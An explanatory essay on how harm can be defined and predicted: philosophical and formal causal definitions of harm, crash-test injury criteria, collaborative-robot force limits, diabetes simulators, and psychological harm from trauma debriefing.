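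The philosopher Matthew Hanser holds that a person suffers harm if she loses some quantity of a basic good, or if something prevents her from receiving one. Richens and colleagues object that this account can't distinguish patients who die because of their doctor from patients who die of their disease. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, would treat suffering harm and being harmed by someone as separate questions. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, we can ask what makes Bob's condition a harmed one, and also what makes it true that Ann harmed him. Hospital records of injuries mainly help answer the first question, but anyone checking a proposed action has to answer the second as well.

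### Bradley's proposal to drop the notion

According to de Villiers-Botha's *Harm* (2018), Bradley thinks the counterfactual comparative account is the most plausible one, but that preemption and omissions defeat it. Bradley concludes that the notion of harm is too messy for serious ethical theory and should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. The violinist's doctor could avoid the word "harm" by telling him how his life would probably go with the drug, without it and on each alternative, and letting him choose.

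A regulator would find it harder to give up the concept of harm, because laws and professional codes already forbid harm. Philosophers would also have to rewrite a good deal, since many ethical theories and arguments appeal to the concept, as *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) points out. Others dispute Bradley's seven requirements for a theory of harm. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) finds five of them unobjectionable and makes a modest case for his own view. In the paper announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh says that counterexamples from special cases have only limited force, but he attacks counterfactual accounts on other grounds.

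Counterexamples seem to have only limited force against a definition used to check for harm. A clinic that approves painkillers can use a definition that gives wrong answers about cannonballs, as long as someone knows where it fails. Both groups that have written formal definitions keep the word "harm" and try to repair the comparison.

### Comparing with a default action

Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account but let the user choose the baseline, which they call the *default action*. It can be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following standard practice. When outcomes are separate possibilities such as life and death, their formula is a sum:

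harm = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

- a is the action somebody took, and ā is the default action.
- x is the context, meaning relevant facts that the action can't change, such as the patient's medical history.
- y is the outcome that followed, and y\* is an outcome that might have followed the default action.
- P(y\* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y\* for this same person, given what actually happened.
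- U is the person's utility.
- max(0, …) replaces a negative difference with zero, so that cases in which the default would have been worse don't cancel out the harm.
- Σ adds up the results for every possible y\*.

Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit. The predicted harm of an action that nobody has taken yet is the average of the harm in each possible outcome y, weighted by the probability of y.

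Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With both treatments 80% of patients survive, so survival rates give no reason to prefer one. Richens and colleagues claim that doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

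Their model gives each patient three hidden characteristics, which are independent of one another. Half of the patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Together these determine what would happen to a patient under each option:

| Without treatment | With treatment | Share on treatment 1 | Share on treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
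| Survives | Survives | 50% | 40% |
| Survives | Dies | 0% | 10% |
| Dies | Survives | 30% | 40% |
| Dies | Dies | 20% | 10% |

If survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default action is no treatment, the expected harm is the share of patients who die but would have survived untreated. This is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both treatments, which is how much each raises the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

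The formula also applies after the fact. A patient who took treatment 2 and died must have been allergic, and there is a 50% chance that she was also robust, so the harm to her is 0.5. A patient who died on treatment 1 would certainly have died without it, so the harm is 0. These numbers depend on characteristics that nobody observes directly, and estimating them from data is a separate problem.

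The doctor estimated that the new drug had a 30% chance of leaving the violinist 2 points worse off than no treatment and a 70% chance of leaving him 2 points better off. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0.6 and the expected benefit is 1.4, and the difference is the +0.8 she calculated before. Now suppose the standard treatment is a different painkiller, which would reliably give him a utility of 17. The new drug would leave him at 12 or 16, so with the standard painkiller as the default, the new drug's expected harm is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 and its expected benefit is 0.

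Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, but they think people usually imply one when they ask about harm. Suppose guidelines require treatment 1, but a doctor gives a patient nothing and the patient dies. Compared with treatment 1, the doctor's failure did harm of 0.6, the probability that the treatment would have saved the patient. If a passing stranger with no duty of care had left the same patient untreated, the natural default would be no treatment, and the harm would be 0. Similarly, someone who keeps her own golf clubs has harmed nobody, but a shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for has harmed the customer.

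For cases of preemption, Richens and colleagues add a choice between measuring an action's total effect and its direct effect. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. The basic formula gives zero harm, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. To measure the direct effect of Alice's theft instead, one holds Eve's behaviour as it actually was, with Eve stealing nothing. Without Alice's theft, Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. The direct effect isn't always the right one to measure. If Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, she does so to change what Eve does. Richens and colleagues would measure the total effect here and conclude that Alice did not harm him. They show that the same equations can describe this case and a theft that prevents a larger theft, so the equations alone cannot determine which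 effect to measure.

### Comparing with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues also use a structural causal model, but their baseline is a level of utility, the *default utility* d, instead of an action. They also use a more elaborate test for causation. In the simplest test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the event. Under their definition of *actual causation*, one may hold some of the other variables at their actual values while changing the event. If the outcome then changes, the event caused it, provided that the description of the cause contains no irrelevant parts.

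They define harm with two conditions and add a third for what they call strict harm:

- H1: The person's actual outcome has a utility below d.
- H2: There is an alternative to the event such that the event, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: If the alternative had really happened, with nothing held fixed, the outcome would have been at least as good for the person as the actual one.

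An event harms someone if it meets H1 and H2. It strictly harms them if the same alternative also meets H3.

The heart attack shows why the elaborate test is needed. In the model, Batman dies if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him, and the cannonball can kill him only if his heart hasn't already stopped. If we remove the heart attack, he still dies, because the cannonball then kills him. But the cannonball did not actually kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and meets H2. With the default set at being alive, it also meets H1. It meets H3 as well, since he would have been no worse off with the cannonball alone.

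In the golf clubs example, Batman's decision caused Robin to have no clubs rather than some, which meets H2. But nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect a present, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at having no clubs. Robin's utility is not below that default, so H1 is not met and Batman hasn't harmed him. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, Beckers and colleagues would set the default higher and conclude that Batman had harmed him.

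Not tipping a waiter has the same causal structure in the United States and Europe, but the default differs. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is receiving one, so a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter. In much of Europe, where nobody expects a tip, the customer does not. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate the amount of harm by taking the default utility or the utility of the better alternative outcome, whichever is lower, and subtracting the actual utility. If several alternatives meet the conditions for harm, they use the largest result. Suppose the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20, but Alice has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by the equivalent of $4. If she leaves all $5, she doesn't harm him, because she couldn't have left more.

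When the autonomous car steers Bob into the safety fence, his utility is 0.5. It would be 1 if he were unhurt and 0 if he hit the stationary car. The default is 1, so his injury meets H1. For H2, the alternative is doing nothing. The car never hit the stationary car, because it steered into the fence. If that fact is held fixed, doing nothing would have left Bob unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury. For H3, that fact is not held fixed. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and Bob's utility would have been 0, which is worse than his actual outcome, so H3 is not met. The car harmed him but did not strictly harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

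Bob adds a third option, in which the car alerts him and he swerves to safety. If he is right about his driving, this option meets all three conditions, and the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues want both sides to be able to state exactly what they disagree about, which here is whether the model should include the third option, but they don't try to settle the dispute.

The choice of default can also change which of two treatments counts as more harmful. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues consider a medication that keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5 and an operation that either cures him (utility 1) or kills him (utility 0). Suppose the operation has a 10% risk of death. If the default is full health, the medication's harm is 0.5 and the operation's expected harm is 0.1. If the default is instead 0.5, because the patient has lived with the medication for years,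 the medication does no harm and the operation's expected harm is 0.05.

### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medication that triggers a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the formula compares her action with itself and the harm is zero. Yet she plainly harmed the patient, although by accident. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison, and choosing one doesn't imply that it is harmless. Anyone who asks whether the medication harmed the patient wants to compare it with no medication, and that comparison gives the right verdict. This seems a fair defence of the formula, but it requires users to work out which comparison the question calls for, and a patient and a hospital may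 disagree about that.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues also object to using no treatment as the default for the two treatments. With that default, a doctor who never treats anyone never harms anyone, so someone who only wanted to minimise harm would rather let half of the patients die than use treatment 2. They set the default at being cured and compare each option with all the others. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients whom it kills, including those who would have died of the disease. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% dead, but treatment 2 would have saved only four-fifths of them, so treatment 1 harms 16%. If the same calculation is extended to leaving everyone untreated, that option harms 46%, because at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of the half who die.

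| Option | Harm with no treatment as the default action | Harm with being cured as the default utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues find it odd to blame treatment 1 for harming 16% of patients when it made nobody worse off than a placebo would have. In ordinary medical language, it is less *effective* for those patients than treatment 2. But the two columns are useful for different purposes. A drug regulator listing the dangers of treatment 1 wants the first column, while a family who learn that the hospital had treatment 2 available may want the second.

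Richens and colleagues also argue that the definition with a default utility counts some harmless decisions as harmful. In one example, a soldier is drowning and his officer has a duty to save him if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer couldn't have saved him whatever he chose. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision meets H2. The default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, or the second sharpshooter did no harm either. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier. H3 doesn't prevent this verdict, because the soldier would have fared equally badly after a rescue attempt. This is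 a serious objection, because the definition reaches the verdict in the same way that it reached the right one about the heart attack, by holding fixed that a second threat never struck.

A single default utility can also cause problems when several people are involved. Suppose Alice has no obligation to give Bob a golf club and keeps it. Eve then robs him, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding the club. Eve harmed Bob only if the default is higher than his utility after being robbed, but then Alice's decision also meets both conditions for harm. Or suppose a thief takes $50 from Bob, and a colleague gives him $50 out of pity. Bob ends up where he started, so with the natural default the theft did him no harm. The full $50 would count as harm only if the default were $50 above what he had at the start.

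Richens and colleagues' last objection is that the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues is impractical to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event caused harm, on their definition, is intractable in general. The time needed is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables, because one has to search through alternatives and through sets of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to involve few variables with few values, so that a computer can check every combination, and they note that the simpler but-for test is much faster. Richens and colleagues reply that even their small model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole allows any dose and any degree of improvement, and nobody can list all of those. Their formula avoids the search by fixing one default action, but it still needs a causal model of the patient.

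Fixing one default also prevents a problem that *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) illustrates with three invented options for latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the others with a less resistant infection, which is still worse than the latent disease.

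Suppose doctors always switch to a new treatment if at least as many patients gain from it as lose. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the doctors switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics, so by the doctors' own test they have ended up with something worse than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities, which can't produce such a cycle. Their example counts people and ignores how much each person gains or loses. Richens and colleagues measure those amounts, so subtracting harm from benefit with their formula gives the same ranking as average utility.

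### The utility function that both definitions assume

Both definitions need a utility function to produce a number, and neither contains one. This problem is easy to miss in the two-treatment example, where survival scores 1 and death scores 0, because hardly anyone disputes that order. Beckers and colleagues typically use the affected person's own utility function but leave the choice open. They suggest that one might use the parent's when a parent refuses a child ice cream. Their default utility doesn't supply the missing scale either, because it is a point on that scale.

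Philosophers often praise the counterfactual comparative account for being neutral between theories of wellbeing, so that hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists can all use it. De Villiers-Botha argues that this neutrality is illusory, because people's judgements about particular cases of harm already rely on unstated views about wellbeing. The formal definitions at least make this dependence easy to see. If the default action is no treatment, the expected harm of the violinist's drug is 0 if playing is worth 1 point to him, 0.6 if it is worth 4 and 2.4 if it is worth 10. If his untreated life sets the default utility, and the drug does make him give up the violin, it harms him if playing is worth 4 or 10 points but not if it is worth 1.

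## Predicting injury and illness

Both formal definitions of harm assume that someone can predict what an action will do to a person. People can do this best for physical injuries and a few illnesses. Almost everyone agrees that a fractured skull is bad for a person, so modellers can set aside most disagreements about wellbeing, and a doctor can check afterwards whether the skull broke. Engineers and regulators already use models that predict such harms to test cars, industrial robots and insulin pumps.

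### Car crashes

Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), an ordinal scale on which 1 is minor, 2 is moderate, 3 is serious and 6 is an injury that doctors cannot currently treat. The grades mostly reflect the danger to life, so a violinist and a singer who break the same finger in the same way get the same grade, even though the injury would probably harm the violinist more.

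The AIS describes injuries that people already have. To predict injuries, engineers crash cars with dummies inside and convert the dummies' readings into probabilities of injury. *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 1999) explains how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, works out the conversion. Researchers put cadavers fitted with sensors through simulated crashes and examine them afterwards for injuries. They record whether each test caused an injury of AIS 3 or above, then fit a curve that gives the probability of such an injury for each reading. They must judge how far to trust each kind of evidence, because cadavers have no muscle tension and their tissue degrades, while living volunteers can take part only in tests too mild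 to injure them.

For the head, the standard measure is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × A^2.5, where A = 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ a(t) dt from t₁ to t₂

- a(t) is the acceleration of the dummy's head at time t, in multiples of g, the acceleration of gravity.
- t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of a stretch of the crash, in seconds.
- A is the average acceleration over that stretch.

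The computer tries every time interval up to a maximum length, usually 15 milliseconds, and keeps the highest result. If the head slows down at a constant 60 g for 15 milliseconds, the HIC is 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418. Doubling the acceleration multiplies the HIC by 2^2.5, or about 5.7, whereas doubling the duration only doubles it, provided the longer impact still fits within the maximum interval.

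Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*, the HIC of a dummy the size of an average man must not exceed 700 in a frontal crash test. (An older option in the same standard uses stretches of up to 36 milliseconds and a limit of 1,000.) To find out what a score of 700 means for a person, researchers used 54 impacts to the heads of human surrogates, including drops onto flat surfaces and sled tests against windshields. The curve that best fits these results is

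probability of a skull fracture = N((ln HIC − 6.96) / 0.847)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to constant accelerations, it gives these risks:

| Constant acceleration for 15 milliseconds | HIC | Probability of a skull fracture |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g | 418 | 14% |
| About 74 g | 700 | 31% |
| About 87 g | 1,057 | 50% |
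| 120 g | 2,366 | 83% |

A car can therefore pass even if the curve gives an average man in the same crash a 31% chance of a skull fracture. In a crash test that NHTSA commissioned in 2012, the driver's dummy scored 584 and the passenger's 157. Both are below 700, but the curve puts the driver's risk at 24% and the passenger's at about 1%. The 1% figure is an extrapolation, because none of the 54 impacts had a HIC below 175. The scores of impacts that caused fractures also overlapped widely with the scores of those that did not. The lowest score with a fracture was 450, and the highest without one was 2,351.

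The maximum length of time used to calculate the score also affects which cars pass. In 1986, NHTSA rejected a maximum of 17 milliseconds, partly because it would have cut the share of cars failing from 46% to 35%. In support of a shorter maximum, carmakers cited a study in which volunteers protected by airbags scored over 1,000 on the 36-millisecond version without brain injuries or fractures. When Eppinger and colleagues compared the two versions on 295 crash tests, 260 passed both, 18 failed both, and 17 passed only one.

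HIC has a weaker basis as a measure of brain injury than of skull fracture. Its link to brain injury goes back to the 1950s, when researchers noticed that 80% of patients with concussion also had a fractured skull. They concluded that they could estimate how much the brain can tolerate by measuring what it takes to break a skull. But a brain can also be injured when the head turns sharply without hitting anything, and HIC doesn't account for rotation. In one set of crash tests, HIC implied a risk of serious head injury between 0% and 22%, while a criterion based on rotation implied a risk between 3% and 85%. The rotation criterion isn't clearly better, since it predicts far more serious head injuries than occur in similar crashes on the road.

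The US standard uses separate measures for the rest of the body. It limits chest compression (to 63 mm in the newer tests) and the force on each thigh. For the neck, it combines pulling and backward bending, because a neck that is bending backwards tolerates much less pull. Isolated cadaver necks failed at an average pull of 1,555 newtons in one laboratory study, while necks bent back by 30 degrees failed at 499 newtons in another. The neck score is the pull divided by 6,806 newtons, plus the backward bending moment divided by 135 newton-metres, and it must not exceed 1. A pull of 1,000 newtons with a moment of 50 newton-metres scores 0.15 + 0.37 = 0.52, which passes.

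These scores don't measure pain, disfigurement, or whether someone can still work a year later. The limits also compare the dummy with an uninjured person, so they cannot show whether a passenger would have been better off in a different car.

### People who differ from the test subjects

Researchers had very little data on the strength of children's skulls, so they scaled the adult limit, and the result depended heavily on the method. For a one-year-old, scaling the older limit of 1,000 by head size gave 1,344, because a smaller object of the same material can survive a higher acceleration. Allowing for an infant's softer bone gave 138. Assuming that the seams between the skull bones matter most gave 659. On the newer scale, where the adult limit is 700, NHTSA proposed 390 for a one-year-old, although its own computer models of the skull had produced estimates of 200 to 300.

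Scaling by size would have raised the limit for a small woman to 779. NHTSA kept it at 700 because it expected women's lower bone density to cancel out the advantage of a smaller head, but it had no data comparing the strength of women's and men's bones.

NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of real crashes excluding rollovers, women had significantly higher odds than men of most injuries of AIS 2 or above. The difference was not statistically significant for serious head injuries. Women in front seats were 18.3% more likely than men to die in a similar crash in cars from model years 1960 to 2009, but only 6.3% more likely in cars from 2010 to 2020. In a separate announcement, NHTSA reported that women had a significantly higher risk in 26% of 150 statistical models of crash injury.

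Some of the uncertainty comes from the crash-test dummies. The Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) confirms that US regulators still use the Hybrid III small-female dummy in frontal tests. That dummy belongs to a generation that engineers based on a mid-sized man and then scaled. NHTSA's *THOR 5th Percentile Female* rates the Hybrid III's head as "good" for realism, but its neck, shoulders, chest, abdomen and legs as "poor". It rates a newer dummy, based on female bodies, as "good" or "excellent" throughout. According to the Department of Transportation, the newer dummy still needs a final rule. In 2026 NHTSA was still working out how to convert its readings into risks of injury, which has to be done before the dummy can improve a harm check.

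### Robots that touch people

A robot that shares a workspace with people may bump into them or trap a hand. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that includes limits on how hard such contact may be. In 2025 ISO moved this material into the second part of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, slowly increasing the force until each volunteer reported that it was starting to hurt. The limit for each point is the 75th percentile of the volunteers' thresholds. If "75th percentile" has its usual meaning, contact at the limit would have begun to hurt about three-quarters of them. The limits on total force come from a review of earlier injury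 research and are meant to keep any injury below AIS 1.

If a robot traps someone's chest or hand against a fixed object, the force may not exceed 140 newtons. A brief blow from which the person can recoil may reach twice that, or 280 newtons, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the 2016 specification makes no such allowance. An engineer who wants to know how fast the robot may move can treat the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

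maximum speed = F / √(μ × k), where 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and the two masses are the effective masses of the body part and the moving part of the robot. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and the hand 0.6 kg and 75,000 newtons per metre. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, it may strike a chest at up to about 0.63 metres per second and a hand at up to about 1.36. The limit is higher for the hand, even though the hand is stiffer, because it is so light that the robot pushes it out of the way. A sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit at a much lower speed, so the engineer has to check both force and pressure.

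Once the robot is in place, engineers can drive it into a sensor with a spring as stiff as the relevant body part. This tests whether they predicted the force correctly, but not whether the force hurts. The evidence on pain comes from the Mainz experiment, in which researchers pressed slowly on healthy adults. The results therefore don't directly show when a quick blow becomes painful, and a hospital that wanted a robot to lift frail patients would need other data.

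### Simulated patients with type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. An automated controller reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump, so a mistake in its software could kill someone. Developers used to test new controllers on animals before trying them on people. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova as a substitute for those animal trials.

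The core of the simulator is an account of the glucose in the patient's blood:

change in blood glucose = glucose from food + glucose released by the liver − glucose used by the brain and other organs that don't need insulin − glucose lost in urine − net glucose moving into muscle and fat

Other equations describe how food leaves the stomach, how insulin under the skin reaches the blood, and how strongly insulin acts on the liver and muscles. A virtual patient is one set of values for the quantities in these equations. The accepted simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 virtual adolescents and 100 virtual children.

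The developers first fitted the model to 204 people without diabetes, who ate a meal containing labelled glucose that researchers could follow through the body. To represent type 1 diabetes, they removed the equations for insulin made by the pancreas, added equations for injected insulin, and adjusted other values. Much of what the simulator predicts about patients therefore depends on measurements of healthy people and on assumptions about how diabetes changes the body.

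A developer can give one virtual adult the same breakfast under two controllers. Suppose her glucose falls to 60 mg/dL with the first controller and to 90 with the second. Doctors usually treat anything below 70 as low, so the first controller has harmed her compared with the second. The simulator calculates both of her potential outcomes, whereas a clinical trial can observe only one for each real patient on a given morning.

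The model's developers validated it by comparing the 100 virtual adults with 24 real patients who had each eaten dinner and breakfast on two occasions. The simulated glucose levels were similar to the 96 real recordings. This is good evidence that the virtual adults resemble patients as a group, which is what controller designers need to reject a dangerous controller early, but it is much weaker evidence about any individual. The developers have had to revise the model, including its behaviour at low glucose levels, where errors are most dangerous. The FDA's acceptance covers only the stage before human trials, so a controller that does well on virtual patients must still be shown to be safe in real ones.

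### Whether a harm check needs a model of the whole body

In his 2024 essay criticising "guaranteed safe" AI, Dickson argued that models like these can't be extended into a proof that something is harmless. He thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years, which is far beyond the 20-minute simulation of one minimal cell.

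Dickson adds that a simulation requires data on the state of the body at the start. In 2024, after years of work, researchers at Google finished mapping a fragment of brain tissue about one-millionth the size of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct its errors by hand. He argues that most serious threats from AI involve people's bodies or minds, so checking for them would require this kind of detail.

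Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is similarly doubtful about a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also objects that even after a system is proved safe within a model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world.

Defenders of the proposals have in mind a narrower check that leaves the biology to people. A synthesis machine could be built to make only sequences that an authorised committee had approved with a digital signature, and its hardware could erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. The machine would need no model of the human body, because the committee would already have judged which sequences are safe. The proof would show that the machine makes only approved sequences, but the committee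 could still be wrong about the biology.

Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, because that condition involves only the program and its motors. Proving that the program will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server is much harder, because she would have to describe every way the rest of the world could go wrong. Similarly, engineers who know a robot's forces well enough can prove that it will not press on a hand with more than 140 newtons, but to prove that it will not harm anyone, they would also have to describe the rest of the world.

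Some defenders also point out that physicists already know the laws that govern everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have built reliable models on top of them. Critics answer that nobody has used those laws alone to work out even how water freezes. In practice, engineers combine theory with measurements made at the scale they care about. The injury models support both sides of this argument. Researchers obtained a usable curve for skull fractures from 54 impacts, without simulating bone cells. But when they had to set a limit for infants, whom they had not tested, their methods gave limits that differed by a factor of almost ten.

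Dickson objects to the claim that a formal model can guarantee that a system in the physical world will never fail, but he accepts rough estimates. None of the three models comes with such a guarantee. The skull curve gives a probability, the robot limits allow some pain, and the FDA still requires human trials after the simulator. His argument therefore doesn't apply to these models, but it does apply to any attempt to combine many of them and call the result a proof that a person will not be harmed.

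Simulations have improved since he wrote. In 2025 the University of Illinois group behind the 20-minute simulation reported simulating the minimal cell's entire cycle of about 100 minutes, including its division into two. Both simulations tracked molecules and the reactions between them rather than every atom. The minimal cell is a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes, so simulating it is still very far from simulating a human body.

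Progress on *digital twins* matters more for a harm check. A digital twin is a model fitted to one patient and continually updated with new measurements. In 2025, researchers at the University of Virginia published a randomised trial in which 72 people with type 1 diabetes completed six months using automated insulin pumps. The researchers built a twin from each person's data. Every two weeks, they tested alternative settings on the twin and adjusted the pump accordingly. Participants could also replay a past day on their twin to see what would have happened with different settings. With this system, the share of time their glucose spent in the target range rose from 72% to 77%.

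The trial is evidence that the twins' advice was useful on average. It can't confirm the replays, because nobody can live the same day again with different settings. The twins also model only glucose and insulin. A doctor could use one to predict whether a larger dose at dinner would make her patient's glucose dangerously low overnight, but not whether a new drug would damage his liver.

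## Predicting psychological harm

In the violinist's model, the drug lowered his mood by one point. Nobody can derive an equation like that the way crash researchers derived the curve for skull fractures. Tests on cadavers can't measure mood, and no ethics committee would let researchers frighten volunteers more and more until they broke down. Most of the evidence about psychological harm comes from people who had already been through something terrible, and from trials of treatments meant to help them.

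### Why the mind is harder to model

Researchers mostly have to ask people whether they are frightened, lonely or depressed, whereas a broken skull shows up on an X-ray. For example, people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) keep reliving a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge for more than a month. Researchers measure these symptoms largely from the person's own account, given in an interview with a clinician or on a questionnaire such as the Impact of Event Scale, which covers how much unpleasant memories of the event bother the person.

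The same kind of event also affects people very differently. *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma* (Bisson, 2000) cites an American survey in which 12% of people who had a sudden injury or serious accident developed PTSD, compared with 80% of women who reported rape. In a larger American survey, 46% of women who had been raped developed PTSD, so even the average effect of a known event is uncertain. People are more likely to develop PTSD if they were anxious or depressed beforehand, had been through an earlier trauma or had little support from others, but none of these factors determines whether a particular person will develop it.

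Some effects appear late. Bisson followed burns patients for 13 months. Of the 20 who had PTSD at the end, eight had not had it at three months. A harm check that ended at three months would have missed those eight cases.

Much of the psychological harm from an event depends on what it means to the person and on who is around afterwards. An engineer can predict a skull fracture from how sharply the head slowed down, without knowing what the passenger was thinking. But about half of Bisson's patients had believed their lives were in danger, and two-fifths blamed themselves for the accident, so two people with identical burns may have very different memories to live with. Similarly, giving up the violin might relieve a man who had been dreading his next concert, but a man whose only friends are the other members of his quartet might become very lonely. A model that predicted mood from the drug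 alone would predict the same mood for both men.

A perfect prediction of distress could still be wrong about harm, because the two don't always occur together. A widow who grieves for her husband is suffering, but few people would want to spare her by making her indifferent to his death. A doctor who tells a patient that his cancer has returned may make him miserable for weeks, but the patient may still be better off knowing, because he can decide how to spend the time he has left. If a hospital used distress as its proxy for harm, its doctors would have a reason to lie to such patients. A person can also be harmed without feeling distress, as Nozick's deceived man was.

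Finally, people react to being measured. Someone who has just been in a crash may start to expect nightmares when a kindly professional asks about them, whereas a patient's glucose doesn't rise because a sensor is reading it. This possibility mattered in the best-known case of a psychological treatment that may have harmed the people it was meant to protect.

### Psychological debriefing

In the 1980s, therapists began to offer *debriefing* to people who had recently been through a traumatic event. In a single session, usually within days of the event, a trained person went over what had happened with them, encouraged them to express their feelings and explained that their reactions were normal. The technique came from efforts to keep up soldiers' morale after combat. It spread to train drivers, rape victims, jurors in murder trials and nurses on cancer wards. Some British police forces and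 some banks in Britain and Australia made it compulsory, partly because they hoped it would protect them against lawsuits.

Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed 15 controlled trials of debriefing, nearly all of them randomized, in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, which they later updated. People who received individual debriefing were no less likely to develop PTSD than those who did not, and no less anxious or depressed. In the one trial that measured PTSD at 13 months, debriefing raised the odds of having it by a factor of 2.5. The reviewers recommend ending compulsory debriefing.

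Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) reported in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* that 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD after 13 months, compared with 9% of those who received no debriefing. But the two groups had differed from the start, despite randomisation. According to Bisson's thesis, burns covered an average of 6.3% of the debriefed patients' bodies and 4.2% of the others'. Someone else had also been hurt in a quarter of the debriefed patients' accidents, compared with 4% of the others'. When Bisson adjusted for differences like these, debriefing no longer explained a significant part of the outcome. In the 103 patients with complete data, the odds of PTSD were 2.9 times as high after debriefing, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 8.8, so these data are just compatible with no effect.

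*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou and colleagues, 2003) reports a trial in Oxford with a longer follow-up. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people in hospital after road accidents to a one-hour debriefing or none, and managed to reassess 61 of them three years later. The debriefed patients reported more pain, more psychiatric symptoms and more trouble with everyday life.

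The effect of debriefing on intrusive memories of the accident depended on how severe the patients' symptoms were at the start. Debriefing made no difference to those who had few symptoms in hospital. Among those with the most severe symptoms, patients who were not debriefed recovered, while those who were debriefed still had intrusive memories three years later. The average scores of all debriefed and all non-debriefed patients did not differ significantly, so an average can hide serious harm to the people who most need help. However, only about 17 of the patients seen at three years had severe symptoms at the start, and those among them who were debriefed also had worse injuries. Adjusting for the injuries weakened the result but did not remove it.

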